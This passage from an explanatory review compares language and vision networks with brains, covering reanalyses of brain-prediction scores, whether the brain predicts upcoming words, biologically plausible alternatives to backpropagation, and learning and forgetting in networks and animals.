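Even with a fair split, we can't tell from the score alone which properties of the text it reflects. Untrained GPT-2 XL has random weights and has learned nothing about language, but Feghhi and colleagues explain how its activity still carries two facts about a sentence, one of which is its length. They added up the activity for all the words in a sentence to get one set of numbers per sentence. One of the network's nonlinear functions makes some of that activity positive on average, so the total grows with the number of words. If each word adds about 0.2 to a unit's total, a five-word sentence gives about 1 and a fifteen-word sentence about 3. A regression can estimate the sentence's length from that unit, and if part of the brain responds more to longer sentences, the regression will predict that response.

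GPT-2 also adds a fixed list of numbers to each word according to its place in the text, so sentences at the same place in different passages produce similar activity in the network even without training. Together, sentence length and position accounted for 98 per cent of what the untrained network explained in one of the passage experiments and all of it in the other. These recordings therefore no longer support the claim that the transformer design is brain-like in itself.

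For the trained network, Feghhi and colleagues added features in steps, from simple to complex, and always held out whole passages. The figures are percentages of the variation in the recordings, not corrected for noise.

| Features | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Sentence position and length | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| + a fixed code for each word | 2.5 | 4.0 |
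| + the sense of each word in context | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| + sentence structure | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| + GPT-2 XL | 3.2 | 4.5 |

Most of GPT-2 XL's score on the passages comes from features no more complex than a fixed word code, which gives "mouse" the same numbers whether the sentence is about a rodent or a computer. In the electrode recordings, a code for each word's position in its sentence did about 91 per cent as well as GPT-2 XL. Hadidi and colleagues got similar results with three other language models. But they confirmed a 2021 finding that models which take context into account score higher than fixed word codes on all three sets.

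In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises through a sentence. The team that first reported this linked it to readers building up the sentence's meaning, and word position may just rise along with that process. The reanalyses show that these recordings cannot be used to distinguish a model of sentence meaning from one that only counts words, but they do not show that the brain's response is mostly about counting words. The recordings are also small and noisy, which puts large models at a greater disadvantage than simple ones, and neither reanalysis covers newer recordings in which people listen to engaging stories for much longer.

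Other studies give some evidence that the match partly concerns language itself. Damage to the left side of the brain is much more likely to impair language than damage to the right, yet early studies found that models predicted both sides about equally well. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* reports that a difference between the sides emerges as models acquire formal linguistic competence, roughly a command of the rules of a language. There would be no reason to expect this from a model that only counted words. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the parts of the brain's response that models miss mostly involve social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on those themes improved the match, although all the texts were stories.

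### An audit that nothing passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much higher bar. The paper, subtitled "Prediction Scores Are Not Enough", reanalyses three main sets of recordings and requires a model to pass four gates:

- Prediction: the model's activity must predict held-out recordings better than nuisance features do, and better than the best of several severe controls, such as random features with the same number of dimensions or the model's own features shifted in time.
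- Relations: the model's pattern of similarity to many brain sites must resemble a brain site's own pattern, much as in the region-by-region test of vision networks.
- Stripping: after an analyst removes one kind of information from the model's activity, such as how surprising each word is, prediction must get worse mainly for the brain signals tied to that information.
- Reliability: the model's score must come close to the agreement between repeated brain measurements.

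None of the 146 final comparisons passed any gate. Looser rules would have produced many apparent successes. For example, 1,224 of 2,304 relational comparisons were positive before Jia subtracted the controls.

A result this uniform could mean that language models are unlike brains or that the test is too insensitive to detect a similarity. To check the second possibility, Jia planted an artificial signal in the data, and it passed all four gates. In one set of recordings, a brain pattern from one session also passed the relational gate when used in place of the model. In the podcast recordings, however, one person's brain activity failed that gate when used as a model of another's, so a language model's failure there is little evidence that it differs from a brain.

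A bigger worry is that only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation even before any control. Other groups have repeatedly predicted brain activity from language models, so the audit's data or processing probably lost much of the signal, and controls can't reveal much about such a weak signal. Any comparison that failed the first gate also could not pass the stripping gate. The models were small (the largest had 1.7 billion weights), and 134 of the 146 comparisons came from a single set of recordings. Jia presents the result as a limit on what the analysed data support, not as a verdict on all language models. The gates are a good list of what a strong claim would need, but the lack of passes is weak evidence that the likeness is absent.

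### Better models and damaged ones

If language models and brains come to represent the same things, better models should resemble the brain more. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 630 networks, including 36 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The language models' scores on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests had a correlation of 0.89 with their similarity to the brain. For vision networks, the correlation between accuracy and similarity was 0.53. In some models that the researchers followed through training, similarity to the brain levelled off after about a tenth of the training text, when performance on two language tests was only about halfway to its final level. Shen and colleagues suggest that developing brain-like representations may be a step towards better performance.

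The brain data, however, came from four people looking at photographs, while the language models were given captions of those photographs. A high score means that captions a model represents as similar tend to describe pictures that evoke similar brain activity. This is evidence of shared content, such as whether a scene contains food or people, but nobody in the scanner was reading or listening. Many of the 36 models also belong to a few families, so they amount to fewer than 36 independent cases. And the similarity need not cause ability just because it appears first. Both could result from the model learning which words go together, with test scores improving later because the tests require more than that.

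Shen and colleagues describe the result as convergent evolution, like the separate origins of camera-like eyes in octopuses and vertebrates. But the origins of language models and brains are less separate than those of the eyes. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* points out that language models go back to ideas about parallel processing that researchers developed to explain the brain.

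Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove a language model's likeness to the brain to test whether it matters to the model's abilities, which correlations across models can't show. They added a second output, trained to predict fMRI recordings, then trained the rest of the model to make that output fail while still training it to predict words. They trained a control model the same way, but with the scans in scrambled order. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from a radio programme.

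The comparison covered more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The versions of BERT (a 2018 model that learned to fill in missing words) and a small Llama model that were trained to be less brain-like did significantly worse than the controls. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance with one set of brain recordings (p = 0.055). With the other set, where the training had removed less of the model's match to the recordings, the results were inconsistent.

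Merlin and Toneva's result supports the claim that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information these tests require. This is weaker than their conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Suppose some brain areas respond differently to nouns and verbs. Training a model to fail at predicting those areas would have to blur its distinction between nouns and verbs, so the model would do worse on tests of word class, even if it and the brain distinguished the two in completely different ways. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that brain scores reflect only timing and sentence length, since losing that information should do little harm to how well a model handles meaning.

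### Sentences chosen to excite or quiet the brain

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to control brain activity. They recorded fMRI responses from five people reading 1,000 varied sentences and fitted an encoding model based on GPT-2 XL to predict them. They then searched a large body of text for new sentences that the encoding model predicted would produce very strong or very weak responses, and showed these to different people. The chosen sentences raised and lowered activity in the language areas as predicted. The odd fragment "Buy sell signals remains a particular" produced a strong response, while a plain sentence about sitting on a couch produced little.

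This is a stronger test than predicting more sentences of the same kind, because the search picks sentences with extreme predicted responses, and a model that relied on a quirk of one set of recordings would probably fail on new people. As with the images that drove neurons in monkey V4, though, a model can be used to control brain responses without sharing the brain's mechanism. The encoding model had to predict only the overall strength of the response across the language areas. Much of that strength depended on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, and a much simpler model might capture both. The experiment shows that GPT-2 XL's activity contains enough information to predict how strongly the language areas will respond, but not that it represents the content of a sentence as they do.

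### Does the brain predict the next word?

People can predict words well when asked. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 50 people guessed each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a half-hour podcast from the ten words before it. They were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave that word, and GPT-2's top guess matched the most common human guess for about half of the words.

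To find out whether listeners predict upcoming words without being asked, Goldstein and colleagues played a podcast to nine people with epilepsy who had a total of 1,339 electrodes in or on their brains. At 160 of the electrodes, the researchers could reliably predict activity from a fixed numerical code for each word. Their predictions were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but were above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, brain activity before the word fitted the guess, and activity afterwards fitted the word actually spoken. The researchers conclude that brains and language models both continuously predict the next word, although their internal mechanisms differ.

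The early signal could also arise without prediction. A listener who has just heard "peanut" is still processing it when "butter" begins. Because the two words often occur together, their codes are related, and the code for "butter" can predict activity that concerns only "peanut". Goldstein and colleagues removed the contribution of the previous word's code and still found the early signal. But the podcast runs at nearly three words a second, so 800 milliseconds covers more than two words, and activity from earlier words could remain. Using GPT-2's wrong predictions has the same problem, because GPT-2 computes them from the words the listener has just heard.

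The brain might also predict further ahead than the next word. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed fMRI from 304 people listening to short stories and report that adding predictions over several timescales to a language model's activity improved its match to the brain recordings. If they are right, a network trained only to predict the next word is an incomplete model of what the brain predicts.

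Schrimpf and colleagues' main evidence that the brain processes language by predicting words was that models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 36 of the original models, using fair splits between training and test data and the best extraction method for each model. The correlation was significant only when they included the two models that give each word a fixed code, which do poorly at both tasks. Among the 34 models that use context, it was not significant in any of the three datasets. Models trained to predict the next word also lost their advantage over models that see the words on both sides of a gap. Part of that advantage had come from using only the network's activity at the final full stop of each sentence, which disadvantaged the two-sided models.

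Hadidi and colleagues limit this conclusion to the three sets. Studies with more data and longer stories often find that models that predict the next word better also match the brain better. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports a similar advantage for larger models, which usually also predict words better.

Such a correlation could be real without showing that the brain predicts words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth argue that language models match the brain because they have found good features. To predict the next word well, a model has to keep track of grammar, topic and who did what to whom. A brain needs the same information to understand a sentence, whether or not it predicts words, so an encoding model would work in either case.

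The two accounts make different predictions about the layers within a single model. If the shared goal of predicting words explains the match, the layers that best predict the next word should also best predict the brain. Antonello and Huth found that those layers predicted the brain worse than other layers did. Across many kinds of representation, the ability to predict words explained the match no better than general usefulness for other language tasks did. Other work has also found that middle layers predict the brain better, including Feghhi and colleagues' stricter tests and *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), which used people listening to stories. Merlin and Toneva's altered models predicted words about as well as the controls did but predicted the brain much less well, so skill at predicting words doesn't guarantee a match.

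Antonello and Huth's account weakens the argument that the brain must predict words because language models match its activity well. It is not evidence that the brain doesn't predict, because a brain that did would need good features too. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* distinguishes explaining how something could happen from explaining how it actually happens. Language models show that a system can learn a great deal of grammar by predicting words, which counts against the claim that this is impossible without built-in rules. Finding out whether people learn grammar that way requires evidence from people. One useful experiment would compare networks with equally good features, only some of which had learned them by predicting upcoming words. Another would vary how predictable a word is while keeping the preceding words' features as similar as possible.

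### Status of the two claims

The evidence supports the first claim at a coarse level. Language models' activity predicts responses in the brain's language areas to new text, and Tuckute and colleagues showed with their sentences that such predictions can hold for new people. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, reasonably read such results as evidence that models capture dimensions relevant to human language, and hold that stronger claims about mechanism need behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence. The evidence is mixed at the finer level of how words combine into the meaning of a sentence, because word position, sentence length and fixed word codes explain most of the match in the recordings that researchers have checked carefully.

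Support for the second claim depends on how strong a version is meant. There is good evidence that people can anticipate many upcoming words and that their guesses resemble a language model's. Evidence that the brain does this continuously while listening is mixed, because activity left over from earlier words might produce the same signals. Evidence is also mixed on whether language models match the brain because they predict the next word, and the comparisons within single models are evidence against this explanation. The idea that language in the brain is organised around the goal of predicting the next word remains untested, because a network can match the brain equally well if the two share only useful features.

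## Do brains and networks learn by similar rules?

A match between a trained network's activity and an adult brain's is poor evidence that the two learned in the same way, so testing that claim requires evidence about learning itself. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared human fMRI data with networks of a single design, either trained by one of four rules or left with random weights. At high evaluation resolution, the untrained network matched V1 better than the one trained with backpropagation, the standard method.

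The claim that brains and networks learn alike can mean three things. They may face the same problem, credit assignment, which is working out how each connection should change to improve the whole system's performance. They may solve it with the same algorithm. Or they may follow the same course of learning, with the same order, similar amounts of experience, and the same sensitive periods. Two systems can use different algorithms and still learn things in the same order, so evidence for one claim doesn't carry over to the others.

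### Why one signal for everybody is slow

A huge number of synapses contribute to a tennis stroke, most of them many cells away from any muscle. One way for the brain to learn from a shot into the net is to broadcast a single signal to every cell, high after a good shot and low after a bad one, and have each cell do more of whatever preceded a high signal. Dopamine reaches many cells in roughly this way.

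Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, explain why trial-and-error learning becomes slow in a large network. Each cell's effect on the result is mixed with the effects of all the others, so detecting any one cell's contribution takes more attempts as the number of cells grows. Backpropagation avoids this by computing a separate signal for every unit.

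### Backpropagation with numbers

In a simple example, a network has one input, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output. The input is 2, and the weights into the hidden units are 0.5 and 1, so their activities are 1 and 2. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 3 and −1, which gives an output of 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. The correct output is 2, so the error is 1.

Each output weight changes by the error times the activity of its hidden unit, times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, the output weights rise by 0.01 and 0.02. To change the earlier weights, the program calculates how each hidden unit affected the error by sending the error backwards through the output weights. The first hidden unit gets 1 × 3 = 3 and the second gets 1 × (−1) = −1. The second signal is negative because that unit pushes the output down, so it should become less active.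 Multiplying these signals by the input and the step size changes the earlier weights by +0.06 and −0.02. With all four changes, the output is about 1.45, and the error has fallen from 1 to 0.55.

In a deeper network, the program repeats the backward step for each layer. Leaving aside the slope of the nonlinear function, the signals for a layer are

δ = Wᵀe

where e lists the error signals in the next layer, W holds the weights leading to that layer, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places.

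This procedure uses the numbers 3 and −1 twice, once on the way forward and once on the way back. A computer can read them from the same memory both times. A synapse carries signals in one direction, so an error signal in the brain would have to return through different fibres and synapses. Those synapses would also need strengths of 3 and −1, and would have to stay equal to the forward ones as learning changed them. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. Chemical messages can travel back along a nerve fibre, but Lillicrap and colleagues point out that these messages are orders of magnitude too slow.

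In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) stress that error signals in backpropagation travel separately from the network's activity and don't influence it, whereas known feedback in the brain does. Most proposed substitutes for backpropagation also need separate forward and backward phases, and the researchers knew of no straightforward evidence for such phases in the brain.

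### Random feedback can work

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return connections don't need to copy the forward ones. Suppose they have fixed, arbitrary strengths of 1 and 2. The hidden units then receive signals of 1 and 2 instead of 3 and −1, and the second signal has the wrong sign. But together the two signals point 82 degrees away from the correct direction, and a small enough step in any direction less than 90 degrees away reduces the error.

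The angle then tends to shrink during training, because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. If the example starts again with all its forward weights near zero, the first update changes the hidden units' input weights in proportion to the error times the feedback weights, 1 and 2. The hidden activities are then also proportional to the error times 1 and 2. The output weights change by the error times those activities, so their changes are proportional to the error squared times 1 and 2. The error squared is never negative, so the output weights move towards the feedback weights whatever the sign of the error. Lillicrap and colleagues called this feedback alignment.

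They tested it on recognising handwritten digits, where its error was 2.1 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for backpropagation. After they deleted half of the forward and half of the feedback connections at random, its error was still only 2.4 per cent. The angle never fell to zero, so learning can work well with signals that are only roughly right.

### From digits to photographs

Bartunov and colleagues argued that a theory of human learning should work on hard tasks as well as easy ones like recognizing digits, so they used ImageNet. Each unit in their networks sees a small patch of the image but shares no weights with other units, because a convolutional network's shared weights would require many synapses in different places to stay exactly equal. Besides feedback alignment, they tested target propagation, which sends back desired activities instead of errors. It gets these activities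 by training a second set of connections to run each layer approximately in reverse.

Both methods did fairly well on digits and almost completely failed on ImageNet. Backpropagation also did badly in these restricted networks, though not nearly as badly. In *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) then tried standard convolutional designs and a rule called sign-symmetry, in which each return connection shares its forward partner's sign but not its size. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) collects later results, including those for the weight mirror and product feedback alignment.

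| Learning rule | Network | Error on ImageNet (%) | Error with backpropagation (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation, best version | No shared weights | 98.3 | 71.4 | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | No shared weights | 93.1 | 71.4 | Bartunov and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 90.5 | 33.1 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Sign-symmetry | ResNet-18 | 37.9 | 33.1 | Xiao and colleagues |
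| Weight mirror | ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 22.9 | *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* |
| Product feedback alignment, best version | ResNet-18 | 30.7 | 30.3 | *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* |

Sign-symmetry even had a slightly lower error rate than backpropagation in AlexNet (47.6 against 49.2 per cent). But it still requires every return connection to have the same sign as its partner, and to change sign whenever its partner does. Xiao and colleagues suggest that chemical signals could guide fibres into matching pairs during development, but they say nobody knows whether the brain is wired this way.

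The weight mirror, which Akrout and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns the return weights from noise. If the first hidden unit in the example fires at random while nothing else is happening, the output moves three times as much as the unit. A return synapse that strengthens in proportion to the product of the two activities will, on average, settle at a strength proportional to 3. No part of the network needs access to another part's weights. The method needs periods set aside for noise and still needs a separate pathway to carry errors.

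The weight transport problem is therefore no longer a good reason to think that brains could not do something like backpropagation. But these results do not show that brains do it, because several quite different learning rules now reach nearly the same accuracy. The results also come from image classifiers, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* notes that nobody has reported product feedback alignment working at the scale of a GPT model.

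### Changing activity before changing weights

All these rules send back a signal and then change the weights. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose a different order, which they call prospective configuration. The network's activity first settles into a pattern that fits both the input and the correct output. The weights then change so that the network will produce this pattern by itself next time.

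In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing, but still smells the salmon. Suppose one hidden unit connects the sight to both expectations, with every weight and activity equal to 1. Backpropagation sends the error about the sound back to the hidden unit and weakens the connection from the sight to that unit, which the smell also depends on. With a step size of 0.2, the expected sound falls to 0.64 the next day, but the expected smell also wrongly falls, to 0.80.

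In the simplest version of prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity h settles where it minimises the sum of squared mismatches:

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The terms compare h with the value predicted from sight, the silence with the expected sound, and the actual smell with the expected smell. The minimum is at h = 2/3. At that activity the expected smell is too weak, so the weight towards smell rises and partly makes up for the weaker input. With a step size that lowers the expected sound about as much as before, to 0.65, the expected smell falls only to 0.93. The network therefore adjusts to the missing sound while losing much less of the learned link to the smell of salmon.

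Song and colleagues compared backpropagation and prospective configuration with existing data from people adapting their movements, from people choosing between options whose payoffs sometimes swapped, and from rats. The rats had received shocks together with a noise and a light. Experimenters then showed them the light without the noise or shocks until they stopped fearing it, and their fear of the noise increased. Backpropagation has trouble reproducing this because it multiplies every change to a weight by that weight's input, and the noise was absent. Simulated networks using prospective configuration reproduced the increase.

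The rat data are suggestive, but psychologists already had other explanations for them. One explanation is that an animal judges a cue when tested, by comparing it with other cues. The noise would then seem more threatening once the light has become harmless, even if the rat has learned nothing new about the noise. A more decisive test would be to record neurons after a mistake and check whether their activity moves towards the corrected pattern before their synapses change.

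### Teaching signals in mouse dendrites

The most direct evidence on the brain's learning algorithm comes from the dendrites of large cortical cells. These cells receive much of their ordinary input near the cell body and much of their feedback on distant branches near the brain's surface. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) built a model that keeps these inputs separate, so a cell can continue processing ordinary input while it receives a teaching signal. The model's local weight changes came to resemble those that backpropagation would make.

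Such signals are hard to look for in an animal because nobody knows which cells ought to become more active to improve a skill. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by choosing how each cell would affect the task. They randomly divided eight or ten cells in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex into two equal groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. The mouse received a drop of sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. All six mice improved over two weeks, mainly because the cells that rotated the pattern away from the target became less active.

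Throughout, the researchers used a microscope to measure calcium, which rises when cells are active, near the cell body and further up the main dendrite. The two signals usually rise together, so the researchers fitted a line to predict the size of the dendrite's signal from the size of the signal near the cell body. They then looked for times when the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than predicted.

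These deviations were opposite in the two groups, whereas they should have looked alike if every cell received the same teaching signal. The dendrite's response was relatively large while the error was shrinking in cells that helped, and while the error was growing in cells that hindered. This happened in all six mice, and also when the researchers looked only at cells whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. Cell type or location can't easily explain the difference, because the cells' roles were assigned at random and the groups sat side by side.

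The researchers also used light to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten these dendrites. This eliminated the opposite signals and disrupted learning. This evidence is limited because the inhibition also made the cells active less often, which alone might hinder learning. The researchers partly allowed for this by setting the target from activity recorded with the light on.

The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Mark Harnett, who led it, calls it the first biological evidence that cortex learns from signals specific to each neuron. That description is fair, but the study does not establish that cortex uses backpropagation. The signals followed the change in the error, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself, and Francioni and colleagues say that target propagation might also explain them. The researchers do not know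 where the signals come from, whether they pass from one layer of processing to another, or whether they change synapses or instead help with what the cell is doing at that moment.

*Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) proposes a theory that would explain such signals. In its model, feedback along specific pathways controls the balance of excitation and inhibition in dendrites, which determines how synapses change across several cortical areas. The model learns to recognise complex images. It also predicts that inhibitory cells should limit the number of independent directions in which error-related feedback can vary. This new prediction is more valuable than the model's account of dendritic signals that were already known. Experimenters could test it by recording many dendrites at once.

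### Deprived of sharp images early on

Two systems can follow a similar course of learning without using the same algorithm. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that covering a kitten's eye in its first months permanently damages vision through that eye, while covering an adult cat's eye has little effect. Achille, Rovere and Soatto ran a similar experiment on a convolutional network in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019). They trained it on blurred photographs to imitate a cataract, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data.

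The network recovered if the blur ended within roughly the first 40 to 60 passes through the training data. Longer blur left lasting damage, in the worst cases raising the final error from about 6 to about 18 per cent. A short period of blur did the most harm early in training. Turning the pictures upside down instead had no lasting effect, so the damage came from the missing fine detail and not just from a change of data.

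Because the network has no hormones or maturing tissue, this is good evidence that learning alone can produce a critical period. The kitten's critical period may have a different cause, since animals also have biochemical mechanisms that open and close these periods.

People generally find a second language harder to master if they start after childhood. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one language before introducing another and found no such disadvantage. The disadvantage appeared only when they added a penalty partway through training that made the weights harder to change. Critical periods are therefore not an inevitable result of learning from data, and the match between networks and kittens doesn't extend to every skill.

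### Which things come first

Language models also acquire abilities in a fairly regular order. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how simple circuits form before the complex ones that build on them. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. It depends on an earlier-forming part of the network that tracks preceding words. In the models the review discusses, induction heads appeared fairly suddenly after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

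Language models and children learn language in only partly similar orders. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, compared 48 small GPT-2 models with 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old. The models learned grammatical skills in a consistent order, but only some stages matched the children's. Chang and Bergen (2022), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found that a word's frequency explains much more about when models learn it than about when children do. Children learn words for concrete things early, which makes sense because they can see and handle a cup, while these models are trained only on text.

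### A hundred million words

The amount of experience differs far more than the order. By the usual estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model, Llama 3, on about 15 trillion pieces of text, or perhaps 11 trillion words. That is roughly 100,000 times as many words as the child hears.

Models may not need all that text to learn what children learn. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition since 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. One of its tests gives the model pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winner got about 85 per cent of these pairs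 right, about the same as Llama 2, which was trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

The word limit still let models go through the same text many times, however. The 2023 winner went through its text hundreds of times, whereas no child hears every sentence that often. In the 2024 round, Hu, Mueller and colleagues found that entries which used more computation generally did better. The organisers therefore limited training in 2025 to ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that new training objectives and designs still produced the best results and that some entries beat the organisers' strongest baselines. The 2025 round also added tests of how closely models resemble people, since a high grammar score is weak evidence of that.

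Children also learn from much more than words. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But pictures haven't yet made BabyLM models more efficient. In 2024, no entry in the text-and-image division beat the organisers' baselines.

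### What evolution has already learned

The comparison of word counts begins at birth for the child and at random weights for the model. But evolution had already shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so the child arguably had a large head start. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* describes the usual analogy, in which training corresponds to experience, and a network's design and much of its starting state correspond to what evolution supplies. On that view, engineers have also filled part of evolution's role by trying many designs and keeping the few that learned well.

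One could instead compare evolution to a model's long initial training, and childhood to the shorter training that adapts the model to a particular job. The model's data requirements would then look modest. The choice between these pairings can change the result by several orders of magnitude, and counting words cannot settle which one to use.

Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the human genome is too small to specify a brain's connections one by one. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Genes must therefore mostly supply compact rules for wiring and learning.

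Compact rules can still produce useful abilities. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* cites networks that can perform simple tasks through their wiring alone, with no trained weights. It also reports that a version of BERT kept nearly all of its skill at recognising paraphrases when its weights were rounded to 4 bits each. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million weights, which at 4 bits each would take up 440 million bits, or about 7 per cent of the genome's capacity. The genome's size alone therefore doesn't rule out inheriting something as detailed as a small trained network.

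Genes can't encode English, however, because languages change much faster than genomes do. Every child has to learn the words and irregular verbs of her own language, and evolution can help only with how she learns them. The objection is a good reason not to treat the factor of 100,000 as a measure of how much better the brain's learning rule is, but it doesn't eliminate the difference in experience.

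### Status of the three claims

Evidence supports the idea that brains and networks share a problem: both have to improve by changing connections whose effects appear many steps away. In the brain-computer interface task, mice changed two intermingled groups of cells differently according to what each group did.

Known facts about synapses contradict the claim that the brain runs backpropagation exactly, which would require exact copies of connection weights and error signals that don't change neurons' activity. Evidence from one area of mouse cortex supports the looser claim that individual cells receive signals suited to their own role in a task. No one has tested whether the brain passes errors back through several stages, as every version of backpropagation requires.

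The evidence that networks and brains follow a similar course of learning is mixed. Blurred images early in training harm vision networks much as early blurred vision harms kittens, and language models and children go through some of the same stages in learning grammar. But language models don't have the difficulty that people have in learning a second language late, and they still need far more text, or far more repetition of it, than a child gets. Predicting what a network will learn next from what a child learns next relies on a comparison that has already failed in several cases.

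## Do networks remember and forget as brains do?

A language model keeps information in two places. Its weights hold what it learned in training, such as the capital of France, and in most products they stay fixed afterwards. Its context window, the text it is currently processing, holds whatever a user has just typed. When a conversation ends, the model retains nothing from it unless it has saved notes, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out.

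*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual comparison, likening the trained transformer to the neocortex, where general knowledge builds up slowly, and the context window to the hippocampus, which stores particular events. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) instead likens the transformer itself to the hippocampus, because attention retrieves related items from partial cues. An argument that used both comparisons would treat the same network as neocortex in one step and hippocampus in another.

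The case of Henry Molaison casts doubt on the usual comparison of the context window to the hippocampus. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could follow a conversation and still knew most of what he had learned long before, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. A language model in use has a similar pattern of abilities. Since Molaison could follow conversations without most of his hippocampus, the context window may be closer to working memory, the small store that people use to keep a phone number in mind. The context window is much larger, though, and can hold a whole book word for word.

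### Forgetting how to add one

Storing new information in a network's weights can erase what it learned before, as Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a network by backpropagation on the 17 sums that add one to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that add two. Accuracy on the old sums fell to 20 per cent within five rounds of the new training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

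People forget too, but usually less abruptly. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then with different adjectives. People forgot the old pairs gradually as they learned the new ones. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot the old pairs abruptly and almost completely.

A single unit with two weights can show the cause. Without the nonlinear function, its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Skill A is to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0), and training from zero produces the weights (1, 0). Skill B is to output −1 for the inputs (1, 1). The unit currently outputs 1 for these inputs, and because they are equal, training lowers both weights equally, to (0, −1). The unit now performs skill B perfectly but outputs 0 instead of 1 for skill A. The weights (1, −2) would work for both skills, but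 training on B alone doesn't find them because errors on A no longer affect the weights.

An accuracy of zero on old material can exaggerate how much a network has forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how quickly networks relearned old material, and often found that a network could soon recover what it seemed to have lost completely. Later work found cases of more thorough forgetting.

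Brains may sometimes forget catastrophically as well. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They switched back to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8, as if they had never learned the 40-second interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. A simple network would behave similarly.

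### A fast learner and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory in 1995 to explain why people mostly avoid this problem. In their account, the hippocampus learns an event immediately. Few of its cells are active at a time, so memories of different events overlap little. The neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which let people apply what they know about robins to a bird they have never seen. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates memories of recent events, and the neocortex learns a little from each one, mixed in with older material.

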